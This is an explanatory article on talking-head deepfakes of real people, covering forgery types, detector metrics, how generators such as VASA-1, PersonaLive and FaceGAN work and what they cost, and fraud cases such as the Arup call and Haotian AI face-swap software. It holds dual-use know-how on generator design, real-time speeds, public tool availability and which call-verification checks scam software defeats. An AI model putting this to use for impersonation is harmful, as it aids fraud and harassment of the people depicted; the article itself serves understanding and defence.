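# Fake talking-head video of real people: how it is made, how it is detected and how it is governed

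## Kinds of face forgery and the terms used to judge them

A deepfake is a video, sound recording or image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Many deepfakes are talking heads, videos of one person's head and shoulders as they speak to a camera, which is also the usual format of a video call or public statement. *From Pixels to Portraits*, a survey of the field (Gowda, Pandey and Gowda, 2023), lists film production, video conferencing, education and assistive communication among the technology's applications, and impersonation, misinformation and non-consensual synthetic media among its misuses. A generator is a model that produces synthetic video. A detector is a program that scores how likely a video is to be synthetic.

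### Face swaps, lip-sync deepfakes and portrait animation

*The DeepSpeak Dataset*, by Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, divides talking-head deepfakes into face swaps, lip-sync deepfakes and avatars, whose more common technical name is portrait animation. The division depends on what the forger starts with and how much of the picture the software replaces. The dataset is intended for people who build and test detectors. It contains more than 50 hours of video that 500 consenting participants recorded of themselves, and more than 50 hours of deepfakes of the same people.

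| Kind | What the forger starts with | What the software replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | A video of one person and a picture of another | The face, from eyebrow to chin and cheek to cheek |
| Lip-sync deepfake | A video of the target and a new soundtrack | The mouth region |
| Portrait animation | One still image of the target, and speech or video to control the movement | The whole picture, in every frame |

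A face swap needs a performer, whose hair, body, gestures and room stay in the video. Barrington and colleagues note that makers of real-world face swaps choose performers who resemble the target, and they paired their own participants by likeness for the same reason.

In a lip-sync deepfake, nearly everything on the screen is authentic footage of the right person in a real place, so recognising the face, the clothes or the office does not confirm that the person spoke those words there. The audio may be real speech by the same person, taken from another recording, or it may come from a voice clone, a program that imitates that person's voice. The DeepSpeak dataset contains both kinds of audio.

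Portrait animation needs the least material. Gowda and colleagues write the general task as *V* = *f*(*I*, *c*), where *I* is the reference for the person's appearance, *c* is the signal that controls the movement, usually called the driving signal, and *V* is the resulting video. Two of the avatar tools in DeepSpeak, LivePortrait and HelloMeme, use a video of another person as the driving signal, while Memo uses only sound. The person shown in the resulting video never made the blinks, nods and shifts of gaze that appear in it.

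Some fakes don't fit the division well. In face reenactment, software transfers an actor's expressions onto the target in an existing video, so the target keeps their own face but moves it as the actor does. General-purpose video generators are a newer complication. Several, including Wan 2.2 and LTX 2.3, can start a video from a picture, so they can animate portraits even though they weren't designed specifically for faces.

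### Why portrait animation leaves no seam

Face swaps and lip-sync deepfakes usually end with a paste. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) breaks the typical manipulation into three steps: the software finds the face in the original frame, synthesises the new face, and blends the new face into the frame. The blending follows a simple formula, which applies to each pixel:

*I* = *M* × *F* + (1 − *M*) × *B*

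Here *F* is the synthetic face, *B* is the original frame, and *M* is a mask with values from 0 to 1. The result shows only the synthetic face where *M* is 1, only the original frame where *M* is 0, and a mix of the two along the edge, where *M* is in between.

The seam is the edge where a synthetic face meets the original picture. Every camera image has faint regularities left by the sensor, lens, in-camera processing and file compression, and these tend to be uniform across the picture. A synthetic face is produced differently, so the fine statistics on either side of the seam differ even when the software has matched the colours so well that nobody can see the join.

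In portrait animation, the generator usually draws the whole frame, including the hair, shoulders and background, instead of inserting a face into an original frame. In the formula, *M* then equals 1 everywhere and the second term vanishes. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) calls this entire face synthesis.

A fake made from a single photograph with LivePortrait may still contain a join between the head and the rest of the picture. The tool, developed at the Chinese video company Kuaishou (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, *LivePortrait*, 2024), has a stitching module that puts the animated head back into the original photograph. The developers trained the module to hold the shoulders in place so that the two parts line up, which lets the tool handle larger pictures and several faces at once.

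A frame without a seam still has traces of another sort. Most recent generators work on a compressed representation of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. According to Yermakov and colleagues, the decoder leaves faint traces in every image it outputs, whatever happened in the earlier steps. The distinction matters in practice because many detectors have specialised in seams. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, argues that leading single-frame detectors succeed largely by finding the blend.

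### From film dubbing to a single photograph

The idea is older than modern AI. *Video rewrite* (Bregler, Covell and Slaney, 1997) tracked points on a speaker's mouth in existing footage and recombined the mouth movements to fit a new soundtrack. It was the first system to automate all the labelling and assembly that such dubbing requires. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) used an ordinary webcam to capture an actor's expressions and transferred them in real time to a person in a YouTube video. It took the inside of the mouth from the target's own footage and laid the re-rendered face over the original video. *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, to turn speech into mouth shapes. The result was photorealistic, but the training used many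 hours of the president's weekly addresses, and few other people have that much suitable footage.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) loosened that requirement. In a GAN, one network, the generator, learns to produce pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones, while the discriminator learns to tell them apart. Wav2Lip, a widely used lip-sync method of this period, added a network that checked whether the lips matched the sound. *SyncTalk++* (2025) describes Wav2Lip and similar methods as generating only the lips or the lower half of the face and leaving the rest of the video unchanged. Other methods of the time could animate a face from a few reference pictures.

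Diffusion models came next. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that these models learn to recover the noise that developers have added to examples. To make a new video, a model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a condition such as a picture or a soundtrack. This is slow because it takes many steps. Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction and speed of travel from noise to finished data. If the path is close to straight, a few large steps can replace many small ones. *Talk Like You* (2026) uses flow matching to generate a speaker's motion, including personal speaking habits, in a single step. Real-time systems such as Microsoft's VASA-1 are from the same recent period.

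For defenders, the largest change over these years is probably in the material fakes are made from. *FairTalking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from face swapping towards talking heads generated from one reference image and an audio clip. All eight generators in its test collection work this way.

### A recorded clip, a live call and a remote identity check

Barrington and colleagues point out that a talking head raises the questions of whether the picture is real and whether the person is who they appear to be. They consider both offline and real-time impersonation, and name impostor job applicants, fraud and disinformation as the harms. How well anyone can answer these questions depends heavily on the time available and on who controls the camera.

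People judge a recorded clip after the recording has ended, so they can't ask for a better angle. A journalist, a court or a forensic examiner can spend hours or months replaying the file, comparing it with other footage and looking for an earlier copy, although a content moderator may have only minutes. The copy they examine has often been compressed several times, which removes fine detail. The forger also had time to discard any attempt that looked wrong.

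On a live video call, the person on the other end has to decide within minutes whether the caller is genuine, often while the caller is pressing for something. They can test the caller by asking them to move or by asking an unexpected question. But the caller controls the camera and can replace its feed with the output of other software. A forger has to generate this video in real time, which is no longer much of a constraint. Guo and colleagues report generating each frame in 12.8 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card. That is about 78 frames a second, before any delay from the camera and the network, while an ordinary call uses 25 or 30.

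A remote identity check lets a bank, for example, open an account for someone it has never met. The applicant films their face, and software compares it with the photograph on an identity document. The decision takes seconds, and there may be no human watching. Most such systems add a liveness check, which tests whether the face belongs to a living person who is in front of the camera. The bank has more control over the recording than someone on a video call does, because its software can direct the applicant and choose when to capture the picture. But the applicant controls the phone or computer. An attacker can hold a photograph, screen or mask in front of the camera (a presentation attack) or feed false video into the software in place of the camera's picture (an injection attack).

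### False positive rate, recall and AUC

A detector normally returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a video counts as fake. The false positive rate is the share of genuine videos that the detector flags at that threshold. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of fakes that it flags.

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 genuine and 100 fake videos. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 80 of the fakes and 5 of the genuine videos, so its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. The tester then raises the threshold to 0.9 to flag fewer genuine videos. On the same videos, the same detector now flags 55 fakes and 1 genuine video, so its recall falls to 55% and its false positive rate to 1%. A recall figure is therefore almost meaningless without its false positive rate. GenConViT, one of the detectors Barrington and colleagues tested, caught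 98.2% of the fakes in a standard collection but also flagged 43.3% of the genuine videos.

The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine video. The 100 fakes and 100 genuine videos in the example form 10,000 pairs, so if the fake scores higher in 9,400 of them, the AUC is 0.94. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Many papers report AUC as a percentage.

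AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector's score depends on the kind of fake it is tested on. In Yermakov and colleagues' tests for *TwinD*, the best earlier face detector averaged 0.962 on ten datasets of pasted fakes, but no earlier detector averaged more than 0.781 on five datasets of entirely synthetic frames. Their own detector, trained to detect both sorts of trace, averaged 0.956 on those five.

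AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no bank or newsroom could tolerate, so Wu and colleagues also report recall at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. When they trained a detector called TALL on a demographically unbalanced set of faces, it reached an AUC of 0.990 on their test videos, but its recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% was only 68%. Training on a balanced set of the same size raised the AUC by less than 0.01 but raised that recall by 22 percentage points.

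Measuring recall at such strict settings requires many genuine videos. With 100 genuine videos, a single mistake means a false positive rate of 1%. The test portion of FairTalking-Bench contains roughly 300 genuine videos, and 0.1% of 300 is less than one. If the count is by video, the 0.1% setting therefore allows no false alarms, and the recall depends on the one genuine video that scored highest.

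## How one photograph becomes a controllable video, and what it costs

A single photograph doesn't show how a person moves, the inside of a closed mouth, the far side of the head or whatever is behind it. Software that animates a portrait has to get the movement from another source and invent the rest. Microsoft's VASA-1, from 2024, is a clear example. Newer systems have surpassed it, but several still divide the work in the same way.

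### Separating a face from its movement

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *VASA-1*, began by training networks to break a picture of a face into four sets of numbers:

- The appearance volume is a three-dimensional grid that describes how the face looks in a standard position, without any particular expression.
- The identity code describes whose face it is.
- The head pose describes how the person holds their head.
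- The facial movement code covers the lips, expression, gaze and blinking together.

A decoder turns the four back into a picture:

*picture* = *D*(*appearance*, *identity*, *pose*, *movement*)

The developers added training tasks in which the networks swap parts between frames, because training them only to rebuild pictures would not keep the four parts separate. Part of a smile could end up in the pose code, for example, and the decoder could still rebuild every picture well.

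Suppose a woman's head is turned left and her mouth is closed in frame A of a video, and she faces the camera and smiles in frame B. The decoder makes one picture from frame A with the facial movement of frame B, and another from frame B with the head pose of frame A. Both should show her smiling with her head turned left. If they differ, the movement code contains some of the pose or the pose code contains some of the movement, and the training penalises the difference. Without this step, the model copied side glances and lopsided mouths poorly, because they tend to accompany a turn of the head.

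In another exercise, the decoder applies one person's pose and facial movement to another person's face, and a face recognition network checks whether the result still resembles the face's owner. Xu and colleagues tested this on 5,400 clips in which one person's movement drove another's face. The exercise raised the average similarity to the owner from 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match.

Once the parts are separate, the software can apply any movement to any face. It computes the appearance and identity from the photograph once, then changes only the pose and movement from frame to frame. The decoder works the same way whether these come from a soundtrack, an actor or a recording of a stranger. When Xu and colleagues applied the same sequence of movements to different people, each kept their own face. A convincing likeness may therefore lack the target's own mannerisms unless the maker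 imitates them separately.

### From speech to pose, movement and pixels

VASA-1 makes a face speak by generating a sequence of poses and movements that fits the soundtrack. An existing speech network first turns the sound into numerical features. A diffusion model then refines random noise in 50 steps into a motion sequence that matches those features. The same sentence can go with many different nods and blinks, and different starting noise gives a different performance. The model processes long recordings in short windows, using the end of each as a starting point for the next so that the movement doesn't jump.

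The decoder draws the frames only after the motion model has generated a description of how the face moves. This order is the main reason for VASA-1's speed. Other diffusion systems of the time refined the pictures themselves, which contain far more data than a description of motion. VASA-1's motion model has about 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and its face model has about 200 million, both small by current standards.

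The person making the video can also set the direction of the gaze, the distance of the head from the camera and an emotional tone. The developers used existing software to estimate these properties in the training clips, then gave the estimates to the diffusion model alongside the sound. The emotion control is the weakest of the three. It shifts the mood that the model has already inferred from the voice, and the developers did not design it to create mismatches such as an angry face on cheerful speech.

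A technique known as classifier-free guidance sets how strongly the model follows each signal. During training, the developers withheld each signal from a share of the examples, so the model can make a prediction with or without it. In use, the software computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them. For a single signal, the calculation is:

*result* = *with* + λ × (*with* − *without*)

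If λ is 0, the result is the ordinary prediction. Xu and colleagues used 0.5 for the sound and 1 for the gaze.

### VASA-1's speed and realism

VASA-1 produced 512 × 512 pixel video at up to 40 frames a second, more than an ordinary video call needs, with a starting delay of 170 milliseconds. It ran on a desktop computer with a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics processing unit (GPU).

VASA-1's lip movements scored higher than those in real video on SyncNet, a network that rates how well a mouth matches a soundtrack. Xu and colleagues reported average scores of 8.84 for VASA-1 and 7.64 for real footage on 460 short clips, mostly of interviews and news reports. On 32 one-minute clips, mainly from lectures and coaching sessions, the scores were 7.96 and 7.19. Guidance explains the higher scores. Without it, VASA-1's score on the longer clips fell to 7.09, slightly below real video.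 The fakes therefore matched the sound in an exaggerated way that raises SyncNet scores, and people wouldn't necessarily find them more natural. Still, the result shows that a close match between lips and sound is poor evidence that a video is genuine.

The head movements were less convincing. Xu and colleagues measured how much the head's angle changed from one frame to the next, and in VASA-1's videos it changed about 60% as much as in real video on the short clips and 78% as much on the long ones. The movements also matched the rhythm of the speech less closely than real ones did. Cutting the diffusion steps from 50 to 10 improved the lip score further but reduced head movement by almost a quarter, so a developer who cut steps for speed and checked only the lips could easily have made the head stiffer without noticing.

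On a measure of the overall statistical difference between generated and real video, VASA-1 scored 106 on the long clips. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 210, and real footage compared with other real footage scored 29. In 2024, VASA-1's output was therefore about twice as close to real video as the best earlier method's, but still easy to distinguish from it statistically.

### Diffusion at conversational speed

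VASA-1 saved computation by refining only the movement, not the pictures. Systems that did refine the pictures could show finer detail in skin and hair, but they were far too slow for a conversation. Li, Pun and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming*, timed five of them on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The five systems produced between 0.85 and 2.2 frames a second, with waits of 7 to 15 seconds between batches of frames. PersonaLive, which appeared in December 2025, reached 15.8 frames a second on the same hardware, with a wait of 0.25 seconds.

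PersonaLive takes its movement from a video of another person, and it keeps the shape of the target's face apart from the actor's movement with a short formula:

*k* = *s* × *c* × *R* + *t*

Here *c* is a set of 3D points describing the shape of the face in the photograph. The scale *s*, rotation *R* and position *t* come from the actor's video. The generator uses the resulting points *k* to place the target's features in each frame, while a separate code represents the actor's expression.

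Most of the speed comes from using fewer diffusion steps. Li and colleagues noticed that the first step already settles the layout and movement of each frame and that later steps mostly refine texture and lighting, so they trained the model to finish in 4 steps. Most earlier methods needed more than 20.

They also changed the order in which the model processes frames. It holds 16 frames at a time in four groups, ranging from nearly finished to pure noise. Each step finishes the first group, sends it to the screen and adds a new group of pure noise at the end. Frames therefore appear steadily instead of in long batches.

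The delay of 0.253 seconds that Li and colleagues report is the interval between groups of four frames at 15.8 frames a second. The camera, the network and the call software all add to it. The frame rate is also below that of a normal call, although a lighter decoder raised it to 20. LivePortrait, the 2024 tool that draws each frame without diffusion, was already much faster and preserved the target's identity slightly better in the same tests. PersonaLive added the finer detail of diffusion at nearly conversational speed.

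### Single-pass generation and the systems of 2026

*No Distillation Needed* (Han, Markovic and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) then eliminated repeated refinement by returning to the older GAN approach. Its system, FaceGAN, produces the expression and head pose for each frame in a single pass. The researchers reason that diffusion is most useful for complicated data such as whole pictures, whereas 137 numbers are enough to describe a face's movement in one frame.

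Earlier single-pass generators tended to make either jittery or lifeless movement, and Han and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Random noise supplies the variety in a generated performance. Natural movement is mostly slow, so a generator has to suppress rapid changes. If it uses only past and present noise, then suppressing them also removes nearly everything new from each frame. The limit is:

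σ² ≤ ε^δ

In this formula, σ² is the amount of new variation in each frame, ε is the strength of the remaining unwanted frequencies relative to the strongest frequency, and δ is the share of the frequency range they occupy. Reducing the strength of frequencies across 90% of the range to one ten-thousandth of the peak leaves at most 0.025% of the variation.

A live system can't access what the speaker will say next, but it generates its own noise, so it can draw future noise in advance and smooth it over time without delay. When the researchers removed this step and kept the rest comparable, the variety of head poses fell by 22%.

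FaceGAN's total delay is 43 milliseconds on an H200, a more recent data-centre GPU. About 3 milliseconds are for calculation, and the other 40 are spent waiting for the next fragment of sound. The total excludes the network that encodes the sound and the renderer that would turn the numbers into a picture, so a finished video would have a longer delay. Quality does not seem to have suffered. In 684 side-by-side comparisons with four methods that were slower or less suited to live use, 19 participants preferred FaceGAN 57% of the time for naturalness and about half the time for lip movement. Its head movement also varied almost exactly as much as that of real speakers, so systems of this kind can no longer be assumed to show the stiffness seen in VASA-1.

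Zhang and Liu (2026), in *LeapTalk*, generate the actual video in one step. An ordinary diffusion model starts from noise, but LeapTalk starts from the photograph:

*X*ₜ = (1 − *t*) × *I* + *t* × *X*₁ + √(*t*(1 − *t*)) × *ε*

At *t* = 0 this is the photograph *I*, and at *t* = 1 it is the finished frame *X*₁. The noise *ε* matters only in between. Since the frames of a talking head differ mainly in movement, the photograph is already close to the finished frame. During training, the fast model learns to match the results of a slower teacher model, a method known as distillation. The more detailed version of LeapTalk runs at 55 frames a second on an H200, and the lighter one runs at up to 200 frames a second.

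Starting again from the photograph also limits drift. Generators make long videos in pieces and base each piece partly on the one before, so small errors accumulate until the face no longer resembles the target. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this over ten minutes in *AsymTalker*. On a scale of difference from real images, an earlier system, OmniAvatar, rose from 12 after five seconds to 177 at the end, while AsymTalker rose only from 13 to 16. AsymTalker also generated 66 frames a second on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. A forger with a system like this no longer has to keep a call short. AsymTalker's developers trained the fast model on its own imperfect output, while the teacher model it learned from worked from genuine frames.

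*Proxy Avatar Meets Low-Rank Caching* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for consumer hardware that animates one photograph at 32 frames a second on an RTX 4090. VASA-1 reached up to 40 on the same card, but the newer system uses diffusion to refine the pictures themselves. The user supplies speech and picks an emotion. A synthetic performer, trained on one person, acts out the speech with that emotion, and another model transfers the performance to the person in the photograph. An emotion classifier recognised the intended emotion in 75% of the results, compared with 63% for the next best system. The photograph never changes, so the software analyses it fully at the first step and makes only small corrections at the later ones. This raised the speed from 21.5 to 32 frames a second but lost some fine texture.

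| System | Date | GPU | Frames a second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VASA-1, Xu and colleagues | 2024 | RTX 4090 | Up to 40 | Video |
| PersonaLive, Li and colleagues | December 2025 | H100 | 15.8 | Video |
| AsymTalker, Lu and colleagues | May 2026 | A100 | 66 | Video |
| Proxy Avatar, Yang and colleagues | August 2026 | RTX 4090 | 32 | Video |
| LeapTalk, Zhang and Liu | August 2026 | H200 | 55 or 200 | Video |
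| FaceGAN, Han and colleagues | October 2026 | H200 | 25 | Expression and pose only |

The developers measured these speeds on different hardware and under different conditions, so the table is not a ranking.

### Holding a conversation

A live call needs more than a high frame rate. The survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) says that live avatars must keep pace with speech as it arrives, with the lips out of step with the sound by no more than about one frame. A system for recorded video can use the whole sentence to generate the lip movements for its first word.

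In a live conversation, the avatar also has to react while the other person talks. In *Avatar Forcing*, Ki, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a system that responds to the other person's voice, expression and head movement within about half a second on an H100, not counting the time to process the sound. Their reconstruction of an earlier interactive method took 3.4 seconds. When they removed the information about the other person's movement, the avatar stayed still in response to a silent smile.

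An avatar can nod at plausible moments without responding to anyone. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a statistical test of whether a speaker's words help predict the listener's movements better than both people's earlier movements do alone. The words did help for real listeners and for systems designed for two-way conversation, but not for ordinary talking-head generators that receive only one person's audio.

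The voice may come from the same model as the picture. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) describes a system that generates both together at about 20 frames a second on an H200 for at least a minute.

### What training cost, and what use costs

Xu and colleagues give enough hardware detail to roughly estimate the cost of repeating VASA-1's final training run. The face model took about 7 days to train on a workstation with four RTX A6000 GPUs, and the diffusion model took about 3 days. They don't restate the number of GPUs for the diffusion model, so the estimate is based on the same four.

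| Stage | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Face model | 4 GPUs × 7 days × 24 hours | 672 |
| Diffusion model | 4 GPUs × 3 days × 24 hours | 288 |
| Total | | 960 |

GPU rental prices vary by provider and over time. At illustrative prices, the run would cost $480 at $0.50 per GPU-hour, $960 at $1 and $1,920 at $2. If the diffusion model used only one GPU, the total would fall from 960 to 744 GPU-hours.

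This is the price of repeating a known method once, without mistakes. It leaves out the salaries of nine researchers, the failed attempts, the comparison models they trained for the paper, and the existing networks for speech, gaze and face recognition they relied on. It also leaves out the data used in the final run, about 500,000 clips drawn from a public collection and one of about 3,500 people that Microsoft assembled. The full project must have cost many times more than the computing.

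Preparing training data can take a lot of human work. For AVTR-1, Kravtsov and colleagues started with 34,219 candidate videos. Human annotators kept 1,472, which software then cut to 926 hours of usable conversation. But a smaller collection may be enough for some purposes. When Xu and colleagues trained their motion model on a tenth of the clips, the lips matched the sound just as well, although the head moved less.

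Someone who uses a finished model pays for none of this. A system that runs in real time on one GPU needs one GPU-hour for an hour of video. At the same assumed $1 per GPU-hour, a ten-minute call costs about 17 cents. A person who already owns a suitable gaming computer pays only for the electricity.

The practical barrier is therefore access to a trained model. Microsoft chose not to release VASA-1, but other developers have released comparable tools. Kravtsov and colleagues published AVTR-1's trained model, its renderer and the software that runs a live session, all of which work on consumer GPUs. The components have different licences, but these are unlikely to deter a criminal. Anyone who doesn't want to assemble these parts can buy ready-made face-swap software.

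Generating the movement takes very little computing power per stream at scale. One H200 GPU can run FaceGAN for 4,096 simultaneous streams with a delay of 62 milliseconds each, although every stream still needs a renderer to draw the face. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method lowers the cost of misuse. They point out that it outputs no pixels and doesn't imitate a particular person's style, which limits the risk without removing it. The lack of pixel output offers less protection the easier renderers are to get. AVTR-1's renderer is already public, though it uses a different description of movement and would need adapting.

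### What generators still do badly

Head pose doesn't determine how hair and clothing move. Xu and colleagues say that VASA-1 doesn't account for either, and that its output can show "texture sticking", in which fine surface detail fails to move naturally with the surface. Newer systems have a related problem because they must invent anything the photograph doesn't show clearly, and may invent it slightly differently each time. In PersonaLive, clothing gradually changed over long videos until the developers made the model refer back to selected earlier frames. Wu and colleagues' survey of video models lists identity, clothing, background and movement unrelated to speech as things that must stay stable over long recordings.

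Hands are often missing, partly because of the scope developers choose. VASA-1 covers the body only down to the torso, and Ki and colleagues say that their system, which represents only head movement, limits gestures. Wu and colleagues mention VLOGGER, which generates the upper body with moving hands from one image, so a video with visible hands can still be fake.

Unusual movement is hard to generate because training collections contain little of it. The annotators for AVTR-1 kept only videos that showed both faces unobstructed, from the front or at a slight angle, and software later removed passages with implausible motion. The collection therefore has few examples of a full profile or a hand passing over the mouth. Efforts to keep a face stable can also limit movement. Lu and colleagues report that AsymTalker's head movements are somewhat less dynamic than those of some other methods,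 and they suspect that their measures against drift are partly responsible.

Some limits are specific to one design. AVTR-1 keeps the head at the same size and position as in the photograph, so the head can turn and tilt but can't lean towards the camera. PersonaLive copies both size and position from the actor's video, so when the actor leans in, the portrait does too.

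## What fake faces are used for

A forger needs to generate video in real time only when they have to hold an unscripted conversation, as in a romance scam or a job interview. Advertisements, political clips and sexual videos can be made in advance. The best-known deepfake fraud also relied on recorded footage, although people often describe it as live. Someone who approves payments therefore needs different defences from someone who hires remote staff or someone whose own face might be faked.

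### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, received a message about a secret transaction. The message appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain. Kong reports in *‘Everyone looked real’* that it looked like phishing, a message meant to trick the recipient. The employee had doubts but agreed to join a group video call.

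The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the fullest account of the call. Four to six other people appeared to attend, including headquarters finance staff whom the employee recognised. The supposed CFO mostly gave investment instructions. The fraudsters posed as busy senior executives, which made the employee reluctant to interrupt. Apart from a brief self-introduction, the employee had no chance to speak before the meeting ended abruptly.

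The employee then received more instructions by instant message and made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The fraud was discovered only when the employee contacted the British headquarters. According to Hong Kong Free Press, police received a report on January 29.

Police told reporters a few days later that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, and that the fraudsters had recorded the footage in advance. Their account was the same after further investigation. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, says that the fraudsters probably made the meeting from public video clips and the executive's voice, and that there was "actually no interaction" with the employee. The self-introduction is consistent with this, because the recording could have included a pause for it.

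Many later accounts get this wrong. *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (Colman, 2025) says that the employee authorised the transfers after "thorough discussion", and PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting* (2026) says that the attackers ran the fake meeting "in real time". Both contradict the police without offering evidence. The Standard also mentions one-to-one video calls between the false CFO and other Hong Kong staff, which may have worked differently from the group meeting.

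Because the video was prerecorded, an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud, as might a call to the real CFO on a known number. Much of the deception took place in writing, before and after the meeting. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reported that Arup had confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. They hadn't broken into any of its systems. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025).

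The same method worked again that May. A fraudster, again posing as the CFO of a British head office, contacted an employee of a multinational trading company on WhatsApp and held a video meeting that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The employee transferred nearly HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudster altered public videos and played them during the meeting, so recorded footage can apparently fill half an hour if the victim mostly listens.

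### Haotian AI and live face swaps

Haotian AI is Chinese software that replaces its user's face with someone else's during a video call. Its sellers market it to scammers. The user can answer questions and improvise, which was not possible with the Arup footage.

404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, an investigation from May 2026, describes a Microsoft Teams call in which another person used a gaming laptop to appear with the reporter's face, down to the stubble and the bags under the eyes. The fake face stayed intact when he pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. The test shows that the software can cope with gestures that used to break a face swap, but not how often it fools people, since the reporter knew that the face was fake.

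beSpacific's extract *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* reports that the software, Haotian AI, has earned its creators more than $4 million. It works with WhatsApp, Zoom, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and its makers have demonstrated using it to impersonate at least one American police department. 404 Media concluded that the software is probably based on open-source face-swap tools. If so, customers are paying mainly for technical support, which would appeal most obviously to criminals with few technical skills.

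Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, a post on a fraud specialist's blog, puts the price at $1,200 to $9,900. If every customer paid once within that range, $4 million would represent about 400 to 3,300 sales. The estimate is rough because the prices appear to date from 2024 and some customers may have paid more than once.

In the advertisements quoted on the blog, sellers promise that users can cover and pinch their faces "all without any flaws". Hong Kong police had advised people to ask others on a call to cover part of their faces, and the sellers evidently tried to fix the flaws that this check reveals. 404 Media's test suggests that they largely succeeded, at least for the gestures tested.

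According to the blog, Haotian AI was one of thousands of merchants on Huione Guarantee, a marketplace that operated through Telegram. The US Justice Department, which seized infrastructure from the wider Huione group, alleges that the marketplace held payments in escrow for criminals who traded there. Scammers could therefore buy a fake face, stolen identity data and help with money laundering in the same place.

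Such software suits romance scams, since victims often ask to see the person they have been writing to. *Beware of “Face-swapping” Online Friends*, a warning from the Hong Kong investor-education body IFEC, describes scammers who posed as a film star on video calls and convinced victims that they were in a relationship with the star. *LCQ21*, a Hong Kong government reply to legislators from December 2024, describes a triad-run syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to draw victims into cryptocurrency investments. The case involved more than HK$360 million, a larger sum than the Arup fraud, and police arrested 27 people. It is hard to say how much of that money depended on the deepfakes, because they were one part of a longer courtship.

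Scammers also use fake faces to impersonate people the victim already knows. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine* reports that Hong Kong's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025 cost the victim HK$145 million. The scammers used deepfake technology, possibly only a cloned voice, to impersonate an acquaintance and redirect transfers of virtual assets. Fake faces can also defeat remote identity checks, as a Hong Kong syndicate did to obtain online loans in 2022 and 2023.

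### Endorsements, job applicants and political clips

Fake endorsements use a famous person's face to sell something. Jiang's *Deepfake video of Hong Kong finance chief Paul Chan* describes a sham television news clip in which the city's financial secretary tells an interviewer about a rare investment opportunity. The South China Morning Post reported a similar video of Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, later the same month. In an earlier fake, quoted in Chen and Hu's *Deep sham* (2024), Lee appeared to promise that HK$2,000 would become about HK$60,000 within a week, a thirtyfold return that is a better warning of fraud than anything in the picture.

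Hong Kong police knew of 21 fake videos of officials or celebrities between November 2023 and November 2024. Platforms removed all of them, and nobody reported losing money as a direct result. Such a video may still lead to a loss by drawing people into a chat group where other scammers take over, and a victim may never connect the loss with the video. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment clubs that attract victims with AI-generated videos of celebrities and company heads.

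The same document describes impostor job applicants, but only in general terms. In their online interviews, the applicant's lips don't fully match the voice, or a cough can be heard but not seen. The aim is usually to gain access to the employer's private network, so the problem may be serious even if the employer loses little money at first.

In 2025, the FBI counted 691 employment complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $12.6 million. Many probably didn't involve a false applicant. People aged 17 or under filed 246 of all employment complaints that year, so the category includes job seekers as well as employers.

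The videos of Lee and Chan used politicians' faces for ordinary fraud. A clip made to influence an election needs no payment or reply from viewers, so it may do damage without causing any financial loss that can be counted. A correction is also of little use after the vote. In LCQ21, the Hong Kong government said it would set up a rapid response team around election day to watch for false information and refute it quickly.

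### Sexual and harassing deepfakes

The main victim of a sexual deepfake is usually the person shown, whether or not viewers believe it is real. Late in 2024, several legislators in Hong Kong and Macau received emails containing blackmail demands and pornographic pictures altered to show their faces. The Hong Kong government said more than a hundred people had received such emails since early November. Police called the alterations crude, and nobody had paid. The emails used still images, but video would pose the same threat, because the blackmailer relies on the victim's fear of exposure, which even a poor fake can cause.

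Other harassers don't want money. 404 Media reported on a woman who confronted the person harassing her with deepfakes, and the article included a description of how it feels to discover such material: "I literally felt buried." A detector is of limited help here, because proving that a video is fake does not undo the humiliation or stop the video from spreading. Getting it removed is more urgent, and that is a legal question.

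Official figures measure this kind of harm poorly. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, from July 2026, reports 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but gives no figure for those that involved AI, because police treat AI as a tool that a blackmailer may use and don't count those cases separately.

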